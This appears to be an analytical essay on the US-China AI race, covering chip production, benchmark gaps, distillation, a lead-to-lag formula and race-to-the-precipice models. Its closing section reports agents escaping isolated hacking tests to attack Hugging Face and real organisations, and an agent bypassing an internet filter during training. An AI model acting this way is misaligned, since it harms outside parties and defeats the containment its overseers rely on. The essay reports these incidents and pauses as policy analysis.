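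IFP thinks the gap is larger. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports IFP's estimate that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Huawei only 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1% to 2% as many. Dividing Somala and Bye's 1.5 million Huawei chips by seven gives about 214,000 B300-equivalents, so they and IFP partly disagree about how many chips Huawei can make. IFP also counts the whole American industry, not just Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips Google designs for AI, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twice what Huawei will produce all year, if an Ascend 950 is worth half an H100.

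Like Huawei, Alibaba designs chips, through a subsidiary called T-Head that it expects to rely on more. But Chinese designers face the same bottlenecks in manufacturing and memory. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC because the controls keep it from buying the best lithography machines. AI chips also need fast memory. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing HBM3, a type that South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times.

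Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both chip performance and the amount of compute it produces. Epoch AI's longer report puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and possibly around 1% by 2028 if China cannot get foreign memory. Forecasts of this kind depend on Chinese engineers not finding a way around the machines they lack, and Huawei says it has found one. In May 2026 it announced a design method that could, by 2031, give its chips the transistor density TSMC is aiming for in 2028, which would still leave it three years behind in density. If the method works, it could limit the effect of the controls, according to a Lowy Institute report quoted in Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race*.

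The production gap overstates the national gap in one way. Nvidia sells its chips around the world, and some of them reach China.

### The best models

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI measures the gap between the two countries by how much earlier an American model reached the same score as a new Chinese one. It found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, and that the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

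The gap in its scores changes over time. In July 2025 Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3, which scored 145.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 in March, so by that comparison Qwen3 was four months behind. It was still below OpenAI's o3, which had scored 146.8 in April. DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December, scored only 144.6. That put it eight months behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's newest model had by then scored 154.0.

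scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains why such estimates depend on the model chosen for comparison. Companies release models every few weeks or months, and two models rarely get the same score. An analyst can match the follower to the nearest leading model above it or below it, and will underestimate or overestimate the time. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores and compare the lines. The scores themselves are also uncertain. The range for Qwen3 ran from about 142 to 148, which is more than five months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

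Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the countries, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that since January, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal about seven months. Both results can be right, because a single release can raise the frontier by several points at once.

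Two governments, including the US, have also tested Chinese models. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's unit for evaluating AI, published its assessment of DeepSeek's model. A forum discussion of it is titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One participant thought DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks and that the model did worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on held-out tests, which developers cannot see in advance. They also offered a less charitable reading, that American models had done best on tests only the American government could run. Held-out tests are better protected against tuning, but outsiders cannot check them, and the US government has an interest in the result.

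In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a smaller gap. It found that on cyber tasks two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. NDTV reports that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The Nightly notes that even a few months can help in cyber security, because companies and governments can use them to harden their systems before similar attack tools spread.

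### Use across the economy

A country could have the best models and still get less out of AI than a rival that uses slightly worse ones in more places. Revenue is one measure of use. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

That figure probably exaggerates the American lead in AI use. Anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer, and Chinese firms also earn money from AI indirectly, through cloud services and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have many customers outside the United States, so their revenue reflects more than the American economy.

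China may have the advantage in using AI in factories. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, distinguishes a digital loop, in which better models attract users and developers, from a physical loop, in which Chinese manufacturers use AI and collect data that improves it. The commission found that American controls mainly target the digital loop, by restricting the chips used to train frontier models. It found them poorly suited to slowing the physical loop, because factories can run small open-weight models with little compute.

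Beijing encourages this. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's "AI Plus" programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, education and government services. But the programme's aims are weak evidence of what companies have done with AI.

Chinese models have also spread abroad, which their developers encourage by publishing the weights. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese and American researchers used Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Software developers in both countries took up new open models equally fast, but adoption levelled off sooner in the United States. American patents almost never mentioned Chinese models. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use them more than they admit, because lawyers and government customers might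 object.

According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, the US and Chinese governments and companies have little incentive to disclose their progress or constraints, which is a reason to expect little improvement in these measurements.

### Turning a compute gap into time

A compute gap and a model gap are in different units, but a simple formula connects them. Suppose the leader has *R* times the follower's effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that doubling their efficiency counts as doubling the compute. Suppose also that both sides' effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year. The follower will reach the leader's present level after *t* years, when *gᵗ* = *R*. Solving for *t* gives

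*t* = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*.

If the leader has five times as much effective compute, *R* is 5. If each year both sides use five times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, *g* is 15. The lag is then 1.61 ÷ 2.71 = 0.59 years, or about seven months. If *R* is 10 instead, the lag is about ten months.

The next table also includes a case where compute grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in quarterly sales of AI computing power since 2024. With the same progress in algorithms, *g* falls to 7.5.

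| Leader's advantage (*R*) | Lag if *g* = 15 | Lag if *g* = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4.1 months | 5.5 months |
| 5 | 7.1 months | 9.6 months |
| 10 | 10.2 months | 13.7 months |
| 25 | 14.3 months | 19.2 months |

The lag grows slowly with *R*. When *g* is 15, each doubling of the advantage adds only about three months. The lag also grows when progress slows, because the follower needs more time to cover the same distance.

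We can also use the formula to calculate the compute gap that would explain a given lag. When *g* is 15, AISI's figure of a four to seven month lag corresponds to a compute advantage of 2.5 to 5 times. That is less than the sevenfold difference in compute supplied since 2022 and far less than the 25-fold difference in production, so Chinese laboratories are doing better than the formula would predict from national totals.

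Anthropic has claimed that Washington and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in the controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models. By the formula, a 12-month lead needs 15 times as much effective compute and a 24-month lead needs 225 times as much. Nvidia's annual output exceeds Huawei's by enough for a 12-month lead, but a 24-month lead would need a further ninefold advantage, perhaps from better algorithms that China could not copy. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, which is a reason for some caution about its estimate.

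#### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms. If the follower's were half as efficient, the effective gap would double and the lag would grow by three months. In practice, laboratories learn from each other. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI still doubts that such spillovers are big enough to close the gap.

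It also assumes that the leader's and follower's effective compute grow at the same rate. If the leader's grows 15-fold a year and the follower's 10-fold, a fivefold advantage becomes 7.5-fold after a year, and the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level rises from 8.4 months to 10.5.

Comparing compute alone leaves out the money, data and skilled people that laboratories also need. Chan told Congress that Chinese start-ups are short of capital as well as chips. The Lowy Institute report found the United States ahead in every AI field except human resources, so Chinese talent may make up for some of the missing compute.

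The size of the lead also depends on which compute is counted. Google, Microsoft and many other companies split the American total, and a model benefits only from the compute its own developer uses. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5% to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. *R* between OpenAI and DeepSeek is then 5 to 10, giving a lag of seven to ten months when *g* is 15. China could shorten this lag without new chips by pooling the ones it has. In the group's scenario, Beijing gathers two-thirds of the country's compute into one national project.

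### Why the measures disagree

According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that 16 times the training compute would give the United States a lead of about 13 months, close to the 12 months the formula gives. IFP also estimated that Chinese laboratories recover about half of this lead through distillation, leaving 6.5 months. Heffernan's article appeared on a financial news site, which is a weak source for IFP's work, but the 6.5-month figure is within the range that the government testers found.

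#### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A laboratory that is short of chips can collect large numbers of responses from an American model and train on them, so American data centres do part of the computing and the laboratory can keep its own chips for other uses (CNAS 2026). Once a Chinese laboratory has published a model trained this way, others can distil from that model without using an American company's services.

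Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer Moonshot and others of distillation on an industrial scale, with millions of exchanges. Several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Brookings has published the view that the campaigns are serious, but that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognise real innovations in the Chinese laboratories' papers. IFP's estimate of one half is compatible with that view, but it is a rough guess at something nobody outside the laboratories can observe.

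If distillation accounts for much of Chinese laboratories' progress, the gap is in one sense larger than it looks. They could follow American laboratories closely but would struggle to overtake them, because they would run out of better models to copy.

#### Benchmark choice

The most optimistic figures for China came from general comparisons published between April and July 2026. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). In July, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6%, down from between 10% and 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

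A percentage gap is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly scores are rising. On the ECI, the open-weight models trail by 8 points, which is only about 5% of the top score but can represent more than half a year of progress. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best Chinese model in late November scored 47, which was 28% below the best American model's 65.

The size of the US lead also depends on the task. Gradient Flow, a newsletter on data and AI, describes the lead as large and not obviously shrinking in coding agents, which write and test software over many steps. Two models that answer exam questions equally well may differ greatly in how long they can work without a mistake.

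#### Unreleased models

Public comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Axios described the American lead as gone, but noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. If American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the real gap is larger than the public one. It could also be smaller, because Chinese companies may hold models back too.

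#### Compute spent on running models

Much of America's extra compute goes to uses other than training better models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic still used a minority of the world's AI compute, though their share may grow quickly. Other companies use chips for advertising, search and cloud customers, and the labs need many of their own chips to answer users' requests.

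So a sevenfold advantage in chips may show up partly as more users, faster answers and more experiments rather than higher test scores. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that it is harder for export controls to affect a single training run than a whole ecosystem. A Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips for one strong model and still be unable to serve it to hundreds of millions of people. The revenue figures are consistent with this, although lower prices would also help explain them.

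### Was the gap widening or closing in late 2026?

The US lead over China in compute was widening. The American share of new AI compute rose from 2024 to 2025 and again in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to shrink relative to Nvidia's if China cannot buy foreign memory.

The model gap seems to have narrowed until the summer and then begun to widen. AISI's estimate of the gap fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, and Kimi K3 came close to the best public American models in July. American companies then released several stronger models. Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In late November, Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap could reach nine months.

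Some of this apparent widening comes from the measurement. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests to its index on which Chinese models do worse, such as one for how often a model makes things up. The CAISI evaluation had already found a gap of about eight months in May, when other measures showed China catching up. A few months of scores can also mislead, since one strong Chinese release could cut the lag again, as Kimi K3 did.

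The November rule on remote access can't have caused much of the change in models already on sale, because companies had trained them months earlier. But Chinese companies expect it to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow, and Reuters reported that Zhipu (Z.ai) had delayed releases. Smaller laboratories are more exposed than Tencent or Alibaba, which have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and other sources of income.

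The formula gives a rough estimate of the rule's possible effect. If rentals provide a quarter of China's compute and the rule ended them all, *R* would rise by a third, which would add only about 1.3 months to the US lead when *g* is 15. If China also lost its smuggled chips, the lead would grow by about 2.7 months in total. An individual laboratory could lose much more, because Chinese companies have relied on foreign data centres particularly for training. A laboratory that lost three-quarters of its training compute would fall about six months further behind.

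Better defences against distillation could matter as much. Anthropic described new defences in October, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was struggling with American companies' efforts to hide their models' reasoning. If IFP is right that distillation cuts a 13-month US lead in half, stopping it completely would add more than six months to the lead, over twice as much as cutting off all of China's rented and smuggled chips.

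## Does a larger lead make an AI catastrophe less likely?

A larger lead can make a catastrophe less likely if the leader uses some of it to be more cautious and the rival does not become more reckless or hostile in response. Supporters of the chip controls argue that a laboratory with no rival close behind can slow down and test its systems. A simple mathematical model supports this argument, but in the same model a larger lead does no good if the rival's fear of losing grows as much as the lead does. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 after security failures. The pauses with a known length lasted only weeks, and the reported reasons did not include a comfortable lead over China.

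### A lead as time to be careful

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known case for using a lead this way, but his earlier argument was different. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to strengthen its militaries and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition.

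Amodei made a similar argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought that if China could get that many chips, it might take a commanding lead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses. If it could not, the United States and its allies would have such systems to themselves, at least for a while. This is an argument for relative advantage, and it does not depend on anyone slowing down.

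About a week later, Amodei made the safety argument in an interview with ChinaTalk. If the United States and China were level at every stage, he said, each would have good reason not to stop. But if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months making its systems safe and still be well ahead. He preferred to keep the lead by holding China back with export controls, because speeding up American development would leave less time for caution, though he thought some acceleration would be necessary too. He also admitted that the plan might be futile.

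In April 2025, Amodei explained in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he wanted to use the time for research into what happens inside AI models, which developers can run without understanding why they produce a given answer. He hoped for a kind of brain scan that would reveal whether a model tended to deceive people or seek power. He argued that a lead of one or two years could determine whether such a scan worked by the time AI became extremely powerful.

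His own dates make this look difficult. He expected the scan to become reliable within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, but thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Part of a two-year lead would not cover a gap of three years or more. However, he hoped research would speed up, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also thought every advance would help, so even an unfinished scan would be worth some delay.

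In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei combined the two arguments. He thought stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would continue if the democracies stopped. He proposed slowing it slightly instead. Denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully, and a common legal framework would govern competition between their own companies. He thought the buffer could last a few years at most, because China would eventually make its own chips.

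Anthropic has a commercial interest in the export controls, but Amodei also asked for laws that would bind his own company. In a later essay he wrote that transparency laws and export controls "are not enough".

Anthropic has applied a version of this reasoning to itself. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage dangerous capabilities. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The competitor need not be Chinese, so Anthropic could also continue development if OpenAI or Google had a strong model.

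### A model of the race

The best-known formal treatment of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

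Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team values that outcome at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

#### How much safety can the leader afford?

Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival has two options.

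- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI then works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival.
- It can cut its own precautions until it catches up. Because it starts *D* behind, its safety must fall to *s* − *D*, or just below. Winning is then worth *s* − *D* to it.

The rival is indifferent when these are equal:

*s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*)

Expanding the right-hand side gives *s* − *D* = *s* − *se*, so *se* = *D* and

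*s* = *D* ÷ *e*.

The leader chooses a safety level of *D* ÷ *e*, because with more safety the rival would gain by cutting corners to overtake it, and with less the leader would add to the danger unnecessarily. If *D* ÷ *e* is 1 or more, the leader chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for this case.

| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
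|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2. Accepting defeat gives the rival the same payoff (0.4 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by overtaking.

Doubling the lead raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, which illustrates Amodei's argument. But if chip denial doubles both the lead and the enmity, safety stays at 0.4. In the last row, the lead is still the original 0.2, but the rival minds losing much less, so the leader can choose complete safety.

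#### Whose enmity matters?

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. In their derivation, though, the leader's safety depends on the rival's enmity, because the leader tries to keep the rival from cutting corners. For chip policy, this means how much Beijing minds an American victory matters more than how much Washington minds a Chinese one.

Washington could therefore make its own laboratories safer by persuading Beijing that losing would not be a disaster. Amodei's essays give Beijing reasons both to believe this and to doubt it. In January 2025 he wrote that the goal was to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share in AI's benefits for science and medicine. A year later he wrote that a coalition with predominance in AI could contain autocracies. He also described, without clearly endorsing, the stronger view that people could not accept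 autocracy at all once powerful AI existed. A Chinese official who took that view seriously would have reason to put *e* close to 1.

American enmity could still do harm by making the United States less willing to accept an agreement. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Amodei on this point, arguing that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and that a government judging foreign threats should ask whether the country is aggressive. Amodei's 2025 statement that the Chinese government had "behaved aggressively on the world stage" is a partial answer, but he gave no argument for it, and the case for accepting extra danger in order to beat China depends on it.

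#### How long a lead would be enough?

The model measures a lead, *D*, in the same units as safety. If complete precautions would delay a laboratory by *T* months and its lead is *L* months, then *D* = *L* ÷ *T*. Suppose that delay is 18 months. With Amodei's two-year lead, *D* is 1.33, so the leader could take every precaution even against a rival with an enmity of 1. With a six-month lead, about what analysts estimated for the best American models in 2026, *D* is 0.33. The leader's safety would then be 0.67 with an enmity of 0.5, and 0.33 with an enmity of 1.

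Denying China chips lengthens the lead slowly. By the formula in the previous section, going from seven months to 14 would take a compute advantage of about 25 times instead of 5. But a single hostile act could increase enmity a great deal.

Reducing *T*, the time needed to take complete precautions, would also help. If researchers cut it from 18 months to nine, a six-month lead would provide twice as much safety. This would not require slowing China down, and it would work for Chinese laboratories too. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

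#### The nearest rival may be American

The chip controls slow Chinese laboratories but don't widen the gaps between American ones. Suppose an American laboratory leads a Chinese one by 0.4 and another American one by only 0.05, and each rival's enmity is 0.5. Against the Chinese laboratory alone, it would choose a safety level of 0.8. With the American rival also in the race, it chooses 0.1, so its larger lead over the Chinese laboratory does not make it any safer.

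American companies may mind losing to each other less than governments do, which would let the laboratory be more careful. If the enmity between them were 0.1, the laboratory could choose a safety level of 0.5, still below the 0.8 that its lead over China would allow.

Amodei's solution is legislation. He told ChinaTalk that Congress could make every American company take the same precautions, but that nobody could do this for the United States and China together. In the example, a law binding both American companies would let them act as one team and choose 0.8. But in April 2025 Amodei was "quite skeptical" that companies in democratic countries would slow down to address risk, given how much money AI could make. The agreement that the White House and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed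 accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Adding more teams also raises the danger when the teams know each other's capabilities, because it brings the leader and the runner-up closer together on average. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. Chip denial would reduce the danger in this way if it forced weaker Chinese laboratories out of the race, but it would have little effect if the leading group consisted mostly of American companies.

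#### Knowing too much

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk of disaster. In one case, two teams have an enmity of 0.5, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose complete safety. The average chance of disaster is about 42% if both teams know both capabilities, and about 56% if each knows only its own.

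A team that doesn't know where it stands in the race has only an average chance of winning and gains little by taking slightly more risk, but one that knows it is just behind can see exactly how much safety it must give up to win. So public rankings of AI models, or published counts of each country's chips, might encourage teams to cut corners on safety.

This result does not count against inspections under an agreement. Inspectors reveal how much compute a country has, but they also help enforce limits, which this version of the model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it hard to build the trust an agreement needs.

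### What happens after the leader finishes?

In the model, the race ends when someone builds the first powerful AI, and only the winner's precautions matter. In practice, the follower would probably build its own system some months later. A lead can make the leader's system safer without making the follower's any safer.

Suppose the leader's AI has a 40% chance of being safe and the follower's has a 50% chance. If both build powerful AI and the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Doubling the leader's chance to 80% raises the overall chance to 40%, which still leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

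The leader could do better by also using its head start to protect the follower, for example by publishing its safety methods or using its AI to strengthen other countries' defences. Amodei also imagined the democracies using their lead to contain autocracies. That might stop the follower from building a dangerous system, but it would give Beijing more reason to fear losing.

A head start can also protect against criminals and terrorists. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that gives its AI to selected defenders before publishing it. The head start works only if the defenders finish deploying their protections before attackers obtain a similar model. The paper is about releasing models, but the same condition applies to a national lead.

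Commey treats the defenders' deployment time and the attackers' wait for a substitute as random, each with a constant chance of ending at any moment. If the developer never publishes the model, the chance that the defenders finish first is *μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*), where *μ* is the defenders' rate of deployment and *λ* is the attackers' rate of acquiring a substitute. If both take six months on average, the chance is 50%. If the lead keeps attackers waiting 12 months on average, the chance rises to 67%. Defenders who worked twice as fast would get the same result without a longer lead.

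### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) are also reasons not to. People who want the United States to race assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, other countries would have strong reason to stop the leader, even by war. An AI powerful enough to defeat another great power might also be too powerful for its makers to control, and a government that did control it might no longer answer to its own citizens.

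Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Suppose each country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better if *q* is above 50%.

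A lead has two opposite effects on the leader's choice. It reduces what the leader loses by being cautious, as Amodei says. If holding back alone were worth 1 to the United States instead of 0, restraint would be the better choice whenever there was any chance that China would hold back too. But a lead also makes racing more attractive. If only the value of a race between the two countries changed, from 1 to 2, the United States would need to be 67% sure that China would hold back for restraint to be the better choice. With both changes, it would need to be 50% sure, the same as without the lead.

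Amodei's disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is partly about *q*. He told ChinaTalk that he expected the US and China to race by default and that agreements might make things 10% safer. He thought only truly compelling evidence of danger could persuade both governments to stop, and that nobody had produced it. Such evidence would lower the value each country put on racing while the other held back. If he is right that this value is still high, the race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

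Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a broader case in *Against Racing to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They argue that racing to build it would undermine safety research and make nuclear war more likely. They also argue that winning might be worth less than supporters of racing think, because the winner might not be able to dominate the losers. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence.

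If the winner could not dominate the losers, a rival could expect to survive defeat and would have lower enmity, so the leader could be more careful. That would help Amodei's argument, but it would also remove much of his reason for wanting to be first.

#### The lead as an argument against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which politicians and companies treat safety rules as an obstacle to beating a rival in the AI race. He argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows companies down a great deal, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

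As evidence of how long a lead lasts, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a small percentage gap can represent several months of progress. But nobody has measured a lead as long as the one Amodei had in mind when he talked about using six months of it.

Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards led to electric-car makers such as Tesla and BYD instead of destroying the car industry. In the terms of the race model, he is saying that *T* is small. If so, American laboratories could take more precautions with the lead they already have, and the case for widening it would be weaker. He may be too optimistic about the most demanding precautions, because holding a model back for six months to study it delays its release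 even if the rule is well drafted.

Abiri's criticism applies mainly to policies that speed up AI by removing safeguards. Amodei wants almost the opposite, to hold China back so that American companies can accept more safeguards. The danger is that governments will adopt the export controls without the safeguards. In January 2026, Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected both export controls and judicious regulation. Since then, the US government has tightened some of the controls, but it has not passed a law requiring leading American laboratories to use any of their lead to improve safety.

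### Could a lead provoke sabotage?

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would prevent any country from dominating others through AI. They would see the project as a threat to their survival and try to disable it. They might begin by spying and secretly tampering with training, and eventually attack the data centres. This is the reasoning behind mutual assured AI malfunction, the proposal that Fujimoto and Benz discuss.

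If they are right, a large lead could shorten the time available for safety. An American laboratory with a two-year lead might plan to spend six months on testing. During those months, Beijing would know that the laboratory had the most powerful system in the world, that China had nothing comparable, and that it might soon be too late to act. The pause for testing would therefore also give China an opportunity to attack.

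The race model partly answers this. When the leader chooses *D* ÷ *e* and the lead is too short for complete safety, accepting defeat is worth *D*(1 − *e*) ÷ *e* to the rival. With an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 also doubles the value of defeat, from 0.2 to 0.4. The rival is better off with a larger American lead because the leader is less likely to cause a disaster that would harm everyone. But with an enmity of 1, defeat is worth nothing to the rival, however long the lead. The rival then has little reason to tolerate the leader's project, so sabotage is most likely when a lead comes with hostility.

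China also has practical reasons to hold back from sabotage. The United States might retaliate, and an attack on American soil could lead to a war that harmed China far more than losing an AI race would. Sabotage might also delay a project only briefly, especially if the company had copies of its model elsewhere. These reasons weaken the argument but do not refute it, because a government that expected permanent subordination might accept large risks to prevent it.

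Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to track advanced AI chips and keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors, but their argument counts against controls meant to give one country dominance. Amodei's writing includes both kinds of aim. He wants to keep AI weapons from dictators, and he has also described a "commanding and long-lasting lead" for the United States and its allies as a possible result.

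### What did OpenAI and Anthropic do with their lead?

The events of 2026 are a modest test of whether those in the lead use their time to be careful. By that summer, the leading American companies had systems that could break into computer networks with little help, and OpenAI and Anthropic had lost control of some of these systems during tests or training.

#### OpenAI's summer pause

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined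 the attack.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for models OpenAI was preparing to release. In *Path to Astra* (2026) OpenAI said it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

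Two weeks is 6% to 12% of a lead of four to eight months, much less than the quarter of a two-year lead that Amodei had suggested spending. OpenAI also did not stop all its work, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September.

#### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's hacking tests also caused trouble. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

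Anthropic's February policy had tied pausing to a significant lead. By July the best Chinese models were only months behind, and Anthropic also had strong American competitors. So Anthropic paused some risky work when its lead was not especially large. A company gives up much less in a partial pause than it would by ceasing to develop a new model, and the policy may matter more if Anthropic ever has to consider that.

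#### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI gave no date for resuming, saying it would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards.

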